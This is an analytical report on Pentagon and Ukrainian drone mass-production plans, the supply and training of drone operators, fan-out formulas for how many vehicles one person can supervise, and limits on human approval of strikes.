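People in uniform aren't trained operators, however, and the Pentagon seems to have given operators less thought than hardware. Campbell and McCubrey, in *The Department of Defense’s Roadmap to Mass Autonomy*, call staffing "an area of significant hand waving" and write that efforts to equip units have overshadowed efforts to staff and train them. They expect operators will need to reconfigure vehicles and payloads quickly as missions change, often with poor communications, which is more than a short course in flying would cover. They also quote the Navy's new drone boat squadron as saying it had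 no guidance to turn to because its members were still writing the manuals. Campbell works for a company that builds autonomous surveillance craft, so he isn't hostile to mass autonomy. Clark also told the House Armed Services Committee in written answers that the DIU had not addressed how it would support the new vehicles with training, maintenance and logistics.

This is evidence of a lag that the Pentagon could close with enough time and money. Drones can arrive before it has people ready to use them, and until it catches up, it has to choose between a higher N and idle vehicles. The premise gets stronger as F grows, though. At the Brookings Institution, Kumar mentioned the possibility of "hundreds of thousands of these systems" as a test of supply chains. With 300,000 vehicles, a third in use and three shifts, an N of one would take 300,000 operators, which is nearly a quarter of everyone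 on active duty and more than any plausible training program could supply.

The remaining premise is that each vehicle needs some attention. Weapons on preset routes are clear exceptions, but Clark's (2023) written testimony gives a reason to doubt that software will soon make exceptions of most other vehicles too. He wrote that driverless cars in unfamiliar surroundings had so many variables to control that they could not yet run for long without an operator stepping in. Malloy Aeronautics, a drone maker promoting software for controlling swarms, describes the premise in terms of workload: "More platforms mean more screens, more inputs and more decisions." The company has an interest in describing the problem this way, but its description is plausible for vehicles that someone has to watch.

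A quantity target can't raise N very far if each vehicle needs a lot of attention. If each one takes up a fifth of an operator's time, nobody can handle more than five, and the force with a third of its vehicles in use needs at least 600 operators, even if the Pentagon had planned for 300. The argument leads to a much higher N only if the attention each vehicle needs is quite small but more than zero. If vehicles need more attention than that, a shortage of operators leaves some of them idle.

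### Three senses of "commitment"

One could mean several things by saying that a target "commits" the Pentagon to a higher N, and they need different premises.

The strongest sense of "requires" is arithmetic necessity, meaning that the Pentagon can't do what it has promised without raising N. Showing this takes all four premises, with firm numbers for the middle two. If at least a third of 3,000 vehicles must be in use around the clock, and there can be no more than 450 operators, then N has to be nearly seven. But Replicator's public target was to field systems, which the Pentagon could in principle do at an N of one. It has never published a required share in use or a maximum number of operators, and without them an outsider can't show that a higher N is necessary in this sense.

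Practical dependence is a weaker claim, that the Pentagon could meet its target at the old N but couldn't use the vehicles in the way that made them worth buying. This claim still assumes that each vehicle takes some attention and that many are used at once, since a force that flies its drones a few at a time can manage with a few operators. But the premise about operators can be much milder, because training them only has to be slower or more expensive than raising N, not impossible.

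Kumar's remarks at the Brookings Institution are the best evidence for some practical dependence. She recalled that when Hicks announced "multiple thousands" in August 2023, "we all went to hardware". Software turned out to be the real challenge, and she wished she had thought about it earlier. So the people in charge chose a number and then found out what they would need to make it useful, which is how an implicit commitment would arise. She also said that the technology becomes markedly more complex once more than about 30 systems operate together.

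She described a dependence on software, though, which isn't quite a dependence on a higher N. A commander with 1,000 drones and 1,000 operators would still want software to stop the drones from all targeting the same ship. Berger came closer to describing a higher N when he told the Brookings Institution that autonomous systems were "a way to make yourself bigger than you are". The systems were meant to let troops do more over a larger area, not to replace them. If the number of troops stays the same and the number of vehicles grows, N will probably grow too. But he was describing the Marine Corps' thinking in about 2019, before Replicator existed.

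Showing that the Pentagon has declared an intention to raise N requires an official statement that it will give each operator more vehicles, but none of the four premises. The Pentagon might do this simply to save money, even if it had plenty of operators. A widely shared assumption doesn't count as a declaration. Campbell and McCubrey write that "assumptions abound" about mass autonomy allowing savings in personnel, and they think planners have yet to examine them. This suggests that many people expect N to rise, but not that anyone with authority has promised it.

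### The separate limit on strike decisions

The calculations so far cover only the supervision of vehicles. When vehicles carry weapons and a person has to approve each target, the approvals need a separate calculation, which can give a very different number of vehicles per operator.

Go back to the illustrative force with 1,000 drones in use. At an N of 100, ten operators are on duty. Suppose that each drone needs one strike decision, that all the decisions fall within the same 30 minutes, and that the ten operators make them. Each person has 100 decisions to make in 1,800 seconds, or 18 seconds for each. To give every decision a full minute, the force would need 1,000 person-minutes within a 30-minute window, which takes 34 people. In general:

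Approvers needed = decisions × minutes for each ÷ minutes available

Eighteen seconds per decision is also optimistic, because the decisions may not arrive at a steady rate. If half the drones found their targets in the last five minutes, each of the ten people would have 50 decisions to make in 300 seconds, or six seconds per decision.

In 2021, General John Murray, who then led the US Army Futures Command, asked an audience at the US Military Academy whether a person could pick out which targets to engage and then make "100 individual decisions", and whether that was even necessary (Mind Matters, 2021, quoting Wired). The same article describes an August 2020 exercise south of Seattle in which several dozen drones and tanklike robots searched for terrorists hiding among buildings. No operator could keep a close eye on all of them, so the machines had instructions to find and eliminate enemy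 fighters when necessary.

Better autonomy lets one person supervise 100 drones, but it doesn't solve this problem, because flying a drone and approving its target are separate tasks. Software that holds a course, avoids collisions and reroutes around a threat reduces the attention each vehicle needs in flight. It doesn't reduce the number of targets, or the time someone needs to judge whether a picture shows a missile launcher or a fuel truck. If anything, it adds to the approvers' work, because more drones reach their targets at about the same time. When the operator is also the approver and each decision takes one minute, a half-hour window limits N to 30.

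Allen made a similar prediction at the Brookings Institution. He expected cheap drones to get chips that would let them hit the track of a tank almost every time, which at the time took a highly skilled pilot. He thought the decision to send a drone against a tank would become more important as machines took over the attack. He also said that current AI performs badly in situations unlike its training data, which are common in war.

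Software that recognizes targets could shorten the decision. An approver who sees a picture labeled "launcher, 94 percent" can say yes in a few seconds. But if that isn't enough time to check the label, the software has in effect made the decision and the person just confirms it.

A military could also ask for fewer decisions. If one approval covers a group of 20 drones, then 1,000 drones need 50 approvals, and ten people with half an hour have six minutes for each. This is reasonable when all 20 drones are attacking the same ship, but much less so when they spread out over a town and each picks its own vehicle, because the approver has then agreed to 20 strikes without having seen the targets. The military could instead put people on the loop, where they don't have to approve each strike but still need time to spot mistakes. Ten people checking 1,000 strikes in half an hour have 18 seconds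 for each.

### Is a higher N a cost?

Clark's testimony is a good reason to question the assumption so far that a higher N is a drawback, one that a quantity target might hide. He told Congress that in most missions "increasing operator involvement is more likely to reduce performance than to improve ...". His reasoning is partly historical. Until this century people operated nearly all military equipment, so forces combined their ships, aircraft and guns by following shared doctrine and procedures. Now that vehicles can exchange data directly, there is less need for a person in the middle. If that person mostly adds delay, a military loses nothing by giving each operator more vehicles.

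Clark illustrates the other half of his case with a parcel warehouse. The owner could try to build robots that walk to a shelf, recognize an item and pick it up, as a worker does. Clark says nobody had managed to make robust robots of this kind, and that even if someone did, costs would rise in line with output. Alternatively, the owner could use simple robotic carts to bring the shelves to the workers, who are good at picking items. Adding more cheap carts per worker makes each worker more productive, so costs rise more slowly than output, and both the owner and the customers are better off.

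Clark wants uncrewed vehicles because a commander can combine them in ways that an enemy doesn't expect. On his view, having more vehicles per operator would be worthwhile even if the Pentagon had never announced a quantity target. He doesn't defend that target. He told the House Armed Services Committee that relying on mass alone was probably the wrong approach, because China can produce targets more cheaply than the United States can produce successful shots at them.

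His claim about performance is plausible for work like relaying positions or keeping a formation, but the testimony gives no measurements to support it. If less interference does improve performance, that is a reason to keep one's hands off the controls, not a reason for a higher N. An operator with a single drone can also leave it alone most of the time, and still has attention to spare when something goes wrong. The good argument for giving the same person 20 drones, which the warehouse example illustrates, is that it lowers cost by requiring fewer people.

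Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from the same fact about labor and draws the opposite conclusion. Russell (2022) recalls entering the debate in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked him to support a new campaign to ban killer robots. He told Zeta Alpha in an interview that he didn't really agree with the group's arguments. He worried that if no human has to find the target or pilot the weapon, someone can launch very large swarms, which "effectively amount to weapons of mass destruction". He also told Breaking Defense that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction". The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) defines a system as scalable if having lots more of it is enough to increase its impact.

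If Russell is right, the shortage of operators is a safeguard. With one drone per operator, an attack with 1,000 drones needs 1,000 willing people, some of whom might refuse an unlawful order. With 100 drones per operator, it needs ten. DroneXL (2026) reports a similar warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that misused AI could let a single person direct a large network of armed drones. Militaries today spread authority over many operators who are bound by law, and an attack by one person would bypass that check.

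The obvious reply to Russell is that his argument concerns full autonomy, and the weapons Replicator is known to have bought are far from fully autonomous. According to Breaking Defense, he worries mainly about what follows once the technology and the precedent exist, such as governments hiding vast swarms or terrorists building them in garages, rather than about robotic tanks. Operators who each supervise 100 drones but must approve every target are in a different position, because ten of them can strike 1,000 targets no faster than they can make 1,000 decisions.

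Clark also accepts this kind of limit. He told the House Armed Services Committee that under the Pentagon's new rules on autonomous weapons, commanders and operators would need a chance to decide whether to use a system lethally, and that arranging this was "not trivial". He and Russell may therefore disagree less about N than it first appears, because Clark wants people to do less of the flying and relaying, while Russell's scenario requires that they also stop choosing the targets.

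They would probably disagree about whether one leads to the other. In Clark's warehouse, workers still pick the items. But if the owner keeps adding carts, shelves eventually arrive faster than the workers can pick from them, and the owner must hire more pickers, let the carts wait, or try a machine that picks. A commander with 1,000 drones over the Taiwan Strait and ten people to approve targets would face a similar choice, but with an invasion fleet approaching and no time to train another 24 approvers.

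## Later mass-production plans and where their operators come from

If a military can train operators as fast as it buys vehicles, a quantity target doesn't force each operator to supervise more vehicles. Replicator delivered too few vehicles to test this. The Pentagon's later plans are much bigger, and Ukraine already uses drones by the million, so both give a better idea of what happens to the supply of operators. The US Air Force, by contrast, once calculated how many uncrewed aircraft it wanted from the number that would accompany each fighter.

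### Drone Dominance

Drone Dominance is the Pentagon's program for buying small, cheap attack drones, preferably made in the United States. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers by watching live video through goggles, usually all the way into the target. In December 2025 the Pentagon told industry that it planned to buy 340,000 drones by January 2028 for about $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Maps Major Drone Purchases*. The purchases would come in four phases, each starting with a competition called a Gauntlet, in which military operators fly the drones on test missions. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the plan was to buy 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in the first phase and 150,000 at $2,300 each in the last phase.

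The total soon fell to "over 200,000 drones by January 2028", according to *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, the February testimony to the Senate by the program's senior adviser and manager (West and Metz, 2026). By June the final price had risen to about $3,000, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. The cut in the total may be smaller than it looks, because "over 200,000" could be a cautious minimum. In June the Pentagon still planned for phases to grow from 30,000 drones to 150,000, and the first, second and fourth phases alone would come to 240,000.

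| Phase | Planned drones | Price each | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | $5,000 | 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered by 25 August 2026 |
| 2 | About 60,000 | About $5,000 | Winners announced in September 2026 |
| 3 | Larger than phase 2 in the original plan | Not fixed | Competition expected in spring 2027 |
| 4 | 150,000 | $2,300 originally, later about $3,000 | Competition expected in fall 2027 |

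Metz said in June that the Pentagon had ordered 30,000 drones in the first phase, but the program's public leaderboard showed orders for only 20,000 that month, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). By 25 August, orders had reached 22,320, and companies had delivered 13,440 of those drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* attributes the delay to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with American law, which rules out cheap Chinese parts.

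The second phase is going ahead anyway. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon announced the winners in September and said it would buy about 60,000 drones from them. The orders total $300 million, according to Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions*, so the price is still about $5,000 per drone.

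Drone deliveries are running late, but operator training is further behind. In September 2026, Colonel Gregory Merkl, the Army's director for Drone Dominance, said that the Army had enough small attack drones to equip every squad but that training soldiers to fly them remained a gap, according to Halldale Group's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*. By then, units had accepted 12,080 drones from the first phase. The Army has thousands of squads, so "enough" presumably means a few drones for each.

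Merkl's remark is the clearest official evidence so far that the supply of operators lags behind the supply of vehicles. The gap has appeared at around 12,000 drones, and the program intends to buy over 200,000. The Army responded by making training a priority, and Merkl doesn't seem to have suggested that each operator fly more drones at once.

### How fast the services can train people

None of the services has announced how many operators it will train for Drone Dominance, but the Army has a new specialist job, 15X, with a 15-week course in assembling, repairing and flying drones of all sizes. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* that the course had produced more than 250 graduates by the end of August. Colonel Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs the course, expected to have trained 770 by the end of the year. That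 forecast looks optimistic, because the school would have to graduate roughly one class of about 30 soldiers a week, compared with almost a dozen classes in its whole history.

Gourgues also said that recruiters were sending people "at the rate at which we can receive them". If so, the school's capacity limits the number of specialists more than a shortage of willing soldiers does, and the Army can expand a school.

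However, these specialists probably won't fly most of the Drone Dominance drones. Their training focuses on large, long-distance aircraft and covers small FPV drones as an additional subject. The Pentagon wanted every squad to have small attack drones by the end of September 2026, so many operators will be ordinary infantry soldiers who fly in addition to their other work. The Army can get operators this way without recruiting anyone, but a soldier wearing video goggles can do little else for the squad.

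Training an operator to a basic standard doesn't take long. The Pennsylvania National Guard runs a ten-day small-drone course open to soldiers in any job (Bedwell, 2026, *Drones up*). Infantry soldiers, engineers and an intelligence specialist took it together in February. Tech Times reports that the military operators who tested the drones in the first Gauntlet had two hours of training on each system. Flying under jamming is harder, and a ten-day course is unlikely to make it as routine for every soldier as reading a map, which is what Merkl wants.

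The Marine Corps had no FPV drones in service in October 2025 and 3,500 by May 2026, according to Ceder (2026), in *Marine Corps fields 3,500 first-person view attack drones*. Over that winter it set up six trial courses and eight certifications, and named seven organizations as regional training hubs. *Marine Corps Unveils Drone Training Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Corps aimed to have certified operators across all its infantry, reconnaissance and littoral combat units by May. The Corps later created a permanent body to standardize the training, described in the U.S. Marine Corps' *TECOM establishes Marine Corps Robotics Integration Group and Counter Drone Team*. These announcements don't include the number of certified Marines.

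The Pentagon may not know how many drone operators it has. In October 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit was looking for about 100 drone pilots for an upcoming competition and wanted to create a standing registry of operators across the services, according to *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition* (Terrill, 2026). This suggests that the Pentagon didn't already have a good registry. The Army's newest drone job, robotics technician, won't add many operators, since the technicians will advise commanders on how to use autonomous systems, according to *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026).

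One small organization has published both its drone and operator counts. In February 2026, the Army Reserve Aviation Command had six working small drones and three proficient FPV operators, or two drones per operator, according to *ARAC participates in inaugural Army Best Drone Warfighter Competition* (Windmueller, 2026).

By a rough calculation, the services could train enough people to have one operator per drone in flight. If 5,000 FPV operators each launched ten drones a day, one after another, they would use 50,000 a day and exhaust a stock of 200,000 in four days. The military would run out of drones long before it needed many more operators. A classroom that put 30 students through a ten-day course every two weeks would train 780 people a year, so seven classrooms could train all 5,000 in about a year. The Marine Corps alone has seven training hubs. This estimate leaves out refresher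 training and the need to replace soldiers who change jobs or leave, but even doubling the number of classrooms would be a modest expense next to a billion dollars' worth of drones.

The program does include some autonomy. West and Metz told the Senate that to pass the later tests, vendors would need features that "reduce the cognitive load" on the soldiers operating the drones. Neros, one of the second phase's winners, makes a drone that can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Neros presents this mainly as a way to keep attacking when the enemy has cut communications. It would also free the operator a little earlier to launch the next drone, so each person could use more drones in an hour without supervising more at once. Such features make a higher N easier to reach later,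 but the published plan doesn't depend on a higher N.

### DAWG and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's plans for larger systems are much less specific, including about quantities. DAWG, which took over Replicator, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion, according to an official who spoke to Task & Purpose, while UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* puts the total at nearly $55 billion. Either figure is more than 200 times the 2026 amount, but the comparison exaggerates the growth. The official said the request covers "all unmanned efforts", so some of the money would presumably have appeared elsewhere in an earlier budget. DAWG could also take up to five years to spend it.

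The official listed training as one of the budget's purposes, along with procurement, operations, maintenance and sustainment, but did not say how much each would get, how many vehicles the money would buy or how many people would operate them. A budget of this size would have plenty of room for training, since two percent of it would be about $1 billion, roughly Replicator's total planned cost.

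Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave Task & Purpose a reason to buy drones that does bear on N. He said a drone can defend a position in place of a service member, which "allows you to spread your forces and cover more areas". Like Berger's remark about making a force bigger than it is, this suggests a higher N. But this is Jensen's own analysis, and the budget request doesn't commit the Pentagon to it.

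Congress had not approved the money by mid-October 2026. It had neither passed the 2027 defense budget nor advanced the administration's separate request for a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, according to UA.News, citing Breaking Defense. Defense Daily noted that the House had passed a stopgap funding bill to keep the government open until 11 December. Stopgaps normally hold programs near the previous year's level, which for DAWG would be a tiny fraction of what the Pentagon wanted.

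In July the Pentagon put DAWG, the Defense Innovation Unit and the counter-drone task force under one new office for unmanned systems. In October an official announced that DAWG would become part of Task Force Autonomous Warfare, a new body within Special Operations Command.

The new office has delivered some hardware. On 4 November the Pentagon announced that Central Command (CENTCOM) had received more than 25,000 systems that year at a cost of about $782 million, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. About 95% of these were defenses against drones. The rest were more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed vessels, some of them underwater. Executive Gov describes the attack drones as long-range precision weapons and the vessels as suitable for reconnaissance and strikes.

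The announcement gave no number of operators, but a shortage was far from inevitable at this scale. Running 100 vessels around the clock with one operator each would take 300 people in three shifts, fewer than the 400 sailors to whom the Navy was giving uncrewed systems in 2024. The attack drones might need no operators after launch if they flew preset routes. If they needed supervision, a salvo of 100 would take 100 operators at one drone per operator, for as long as the drones were in the air. That is a lot of people for a single salvo, but Central Command has tens of thousands of troops to draw on.

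Hegseth announced an even larger plan on 30 September. He wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, with some of the powers of a separate military service. A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, will spend a year preparing it. Each service would create a subordinate command to work with it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new unified command with such powers needs legislation from Congress.

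On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported the contents of the project's 30 November planning memo in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and his deputy wanted the command to be ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027. By 4 December 2026, they were to direct the services on career fields and ratings (the Navy's word for enlisted jobs) for robotics. The milestones Vincent lists include no number of operators, trainees or instructors. In the mission statement, West and his deputy mention "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" but not the people who would run them.

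A one-page memo about deadlines could easily leave such numbers for later, and the instruction on career fields shows that the Pentagon knows it will need trained people. But the services could use a career field either to supply an operator for each vehicle or to train a small number of experts who each supervise dozens. They would have to choose between the two before they could work out how many people to recruit. The Pentagon had asked for more than $50 billion before it told the services to create these jobs, so it evidently didn't wait for that decision.

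### Ukraine

Ukraine uses far more drones than any of these American plans would provide. Its defense ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) reports a claim by the operations director of Skycutter, the British firm that came first in the first Gauntlet, that its Ukrainian partner SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month, or one every 23 seconds. He was promoting a joint product, and one drone every 23 seconds would be closer to 113,000 a month. Even at that lower rate, SkyFall could make 200,000 in under two months.

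Ukraine has mostly reached these numbers by adding people. It has had a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, since 2024. The branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, has said it makes up only about 2 percent of the military, which would be about 18,000 of roughly 900,000 people. Many other drone crews belong to ordinary brigades, so the total is larger.

Ukraine could plausibly use millions of drones a year while each pilot flies one at a time, because the same crew can launch one FPV drone after another. The Economist reports that even a small drone can require up to six people. Buying 4.5 million drones a year would supply about 12,300 a day. If each six-person crew launched five a day, Ukraine would need about 2,500 crews, or 15,000 people on duty. Allowing three times as many for rest, training and casualties gives 45,000, or 5 percent of the armed forces. The figure of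 five launches a day is invented, and real crews vary a great deal.

A concentrated attack takes many more people in one place. Russian military commentators described "massive" Ukrainian strikes on 13 March 2026 with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front, according to The Straits Times. If 400 drones had flown at once with six people each, the attack would have needed 2,400 people, many of them close enough to the front for Russia to attack. The drones may well have flown in waves, and the newspaper suggests that swarms may have played a role, so the episode doesn't show how many drones each operator controlled. But even an army with enough operators for a year of fighting could want each of them to control more drones during an attack of this size.

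Ukrainian companies are developing swarm software, and a few units already use it on a small scale. Ukraine reached mass production before it turned to swarms, which suggests that a military can field drones in large numbers without them. But Ukraine had advantages that the Pentagon lacks in peacetime, including conscription and a front line that gives crews constant practice.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

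The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, gave a planning figure of 1,000. He assumed two CCA for each of 200 next-generation fighters and two for each of 300 F-35s:

2 × (200 + 300) = 1,000

The Air Force derived its planned 1,000 CCA from a ratio of two per fighter, so anyone can calculate what a larger purchase would require. Each fighter would have to be paired with four if the Air Force bought 2,000 CCA for the same 500 fighters, or if it bought 1,000 but had only 250 fighters. Nobody outside the Pentagon can do this calculation for Replicator or DAWG, because the Pentagon hasn't published a ratio for either.

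Two CCA per fighter gives an N of two only if both fly at the same time and one person directs them. An F-35's only pilot also has to fly the fighter and perhaps fight in it, so directing two uncrewed jets could take up as much of the pilot's spare attention as directing many more would for someone at a desk. If some of the fighters are under repair, their CCA must either stay behind or join another fighter, which raises N for that fighter's pilot.

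Kendall offered the figure of 1,000 aircraft as an assumption for planning bases, organization and training, not as a purchase target. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to develop the first version, and officials have spoken of buying 100 to 150. At two per fighter, 150 would be enough for 75 fighters. The Air Force also intends to buy later versions, and whether the total reaches 1,000 depends on those purchases.

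When the Air Force picked Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred home of the first CCA unit in 2025, it said the unit would need substantially fewer airmen than units with other aircraft. CCA are semi-autonomous and can mostly sit ready for use, whereas crewed fighters have to fly often to keep their pilots in practice. This saving is in support staff, so it wouldn't change N, the number of vehicles per operator.

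### Which plans depend on more people

| Plan | Quantity and date | Type of vehicle | Published plan for operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | Over 200,000 by January 2028 | Small one-way attack drones | Short courses and a specialist job, with no overall number |
| DAWG's 2027 request | No quantity; at least $53.6 billion over up to five years | Uncrewed systems of many kinds | Includes training, with no amount or number of people |
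| Deliveries to Central Command | Over 1,300 attack drones and 100 vessels in 2026 | Long-range drones, boats and underwater vehicles | None in the announcement |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | No quantity; first operations by October 2027 | Uncrewed systems across the services | New career fields, with no number of people |
| Ukraine's purchases | About 4.5 million planned for 2025 | Small FPV drones | Crews in a drone branch and ordinary brigades |
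| CCA | 1,000 in the 2023 planning figure | Uncrewed jets | Two per fighter |

Drone Dominance and Ukraine's drone purchases scale with the number of operators. Both rely mainly on cheap drones that crews use up one after another, so a military can buy many of them while the number of vehicles per operator (N) stays at about one. The operator shortage that Merkl described is a training delay, which the Army is trying to fix with training.

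The CCA plan depends on autonomy because a fighter pilot can't fly two other jets by hand. Autonomy raises N, the number of CCAs per pilot, to two. The Air Force still has to add a pilot and a fighter for every two additional CCAs, unless it raises the ratio again.

DAWG's budget request, the deliveries to Central Command and the Autonomous Warfare Command could each lead to a high or low number of vehicles per operator (N). They also matter most for a war over Taiwan. All 11 long-distance designs in the second Gauntlet flew 15 kilometers, which Harper reports as a big improvement on the first, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. Most Drone Dominance drones would be of little use there unless their operators were already on the island or on ships nearby. The larger vehicles could cover the distance, but they would have to arrive together to stop an invasion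 fleet, so the Pentagon couldn't keep N low by having each operator use them one at a time.

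## How many vehicles one person can supervise

If drones and boats have to reach the Taiwan Strait together, the Pentagon can use fewer operators only if each one can supervise more vehicles. Researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can handle, called fan-out, from how long each vehicle can run alone and how long it needs attention. On fairly ordinary assumptions, the formula gives about ten vehicles, and fewer once vehicles have to wait for help. In a US Army training town in 2021, one person ran a swarm of about 100 robots, but mostly by giving orders to groups, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to.

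### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine a robot that drives in the direction a person sets until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it keeps working acceptably after the last instruction, and its interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. They prefer the term "interaction effort" to "interaction time" because much of the work is thinking, which is hard to time.

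Dividing interaction time by the sum of the two times gives the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up. Fan-out is one divided by that share:

N = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. It takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator can supervise ten such drones (N = 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10). The "+ 1" is the drone the operator is attending to while the other nine fly alone.

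There is no slack in this result. The operator moves from drone to drone without a pause and returns to the first one exactly when it needs help again. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Both kinds of waiting go into the denominator:

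N = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the same drone waits 2 minutes each time it needs help, N falls to 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

The original formula can also be used to calculate how much attention each drone takes from the number an operator can handle. If someone can keep only four of these drones working, each one effectively takes 9 ÷ (4 − 1) = 3 minutes of attention, even if the operator spends only one minute at the controls. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used their version of the equation this way, measuring how many robots a person could run and calculating the interaction effort from that.

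### Uneven demand and several vehicles at once

Real vehicles don't need help at regular intervals. Suppose that each drone works alone for an average of 9 minutes and then needs an average of 1 minute of help, with both times varying at random according to an exponential distribution. A standard queueing calculation shows that if one operator supervises ten such drones, a drone that needs help waits about two minutes on average before receiving it. The operator is busy only 83 percent of the time, yet on average two or three drones are waiting for help or receiving it.

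The wait depends on N, so the formula gives the wrong answer if the wait was measured with a different number of vehicles. In the example, a two-minute wait cut N to four. But an operator with only four drones would keep each one waiting about 20 seconds, and the formula then gives an N of between seven and eight. For this drone, the wait and N are consistent at about six vehicles, where the average wait is about 43 seconds.

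Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Applying that limit to the simple formula gives seven drones.

| Assumption about the same drone | N |
|---|---|
| Requests arrive on a perfect schedule | 10 |
| Operator is busy no more than 70% of the time | 7 |
| Requests arrive at random, with a wait that fits the number of drones | About 6 |
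| Every request waits 2 minutes | 4 |

The version with waiting time probably gives queues too much weight, because a drone queues while the operator is working on another drone, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as a more conservative upper bound, not a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

Both versions treat vehicles as identical and independent. In combat, vehicles often need help at the same time, since jamming can cut off a whole group at once and drones launched together tend to reach their targets together. An hourly average doesn't show these peaks. If ten drones each need one minute of help at the same moment, the last one waits nine minutes, even if the operator had nothing to do for the previous half hour.

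Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of vehicles, because the operator has to choose which one to help next and then work out where it is and what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich think this catching up is probably the biggest reason why fan-out is limited no matter how capable the robots are. Catching up takes longer when the robots differ, because the operator must also remember what each kind can do. This is a problem for the defense of Taiwan that Clark described to Congress, which depends on mixing undersea, surface and air vehicles.

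Software could choose the next vehicle for the operator, but it needs a good measure of urgency. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of software that ranks robots by lack of progress. A robot with a bad wheel would stay at the top of the list, although it might be best to abandon that robot.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. An engineer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, so that it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator can then handle more robots, but each one achieves less.

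### Orders to a group

One operator can supervise far more than ten vehicles if each instruction goes to many vehicles at once. Suppose the operator spends one minute setting a new task for a group of 20 drones, which then fly unsupervised for nine minutes. The operator can handle ten such groups, or 200 drones, giving each drone an average of three seconds of attention every ten minutes.

*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of research on people and swarms, describes a foraging experiment in which people used two methods of group control and their workload didn't change significantly with the size of the swarm. The survey contrasts this with manual control of individual robots, which several studies found very demanding.

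But group control works only while hardly any vehicles need individual help. If each of the 200 drones needs one minute of separate attention every two hours, the operator has 100 minutes of work an hour, even if group orders take no time. Yet a drone that runs alone for two hours is very reliable by the standards of the earlier example. Group control therefore depends on software that handles nearly all the exceptions, or on a commander who is willing to abandon drones that get into trouble, which is much easier if the drones are attritable.

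### Experiments with simulated drones

To find out how long vehicles wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, most of them officer cadets or serving military personnel. Nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones professionally. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The participant changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the test, gave the orders to arm and fire. Everyone did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

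The researchers divided the participants among four versions of the software, with three people using each. One version displayed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third also warned of busy periods and recommended changes. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Problems that nobody had noticed accounted for 63 percent of waiting time in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the busier session's waiting times into their formula, the predicted number of vehicles per operator fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with automatic firing.

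People using the version that gave advice unexpectedly spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and requests piled up. Software meant to relieve the operator can therefore lower N if it is absorbing enough to distract from the vehicles.

Only three people tested each version, so one unusual participant could have changed the comparison substantially, and Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the small sample limits how far the results generalize. Every participant supervised exactly four drones. The experiment shows that waiting matters a lot at that number, but the figures for other numbers of drones come from the formula, not from observation.

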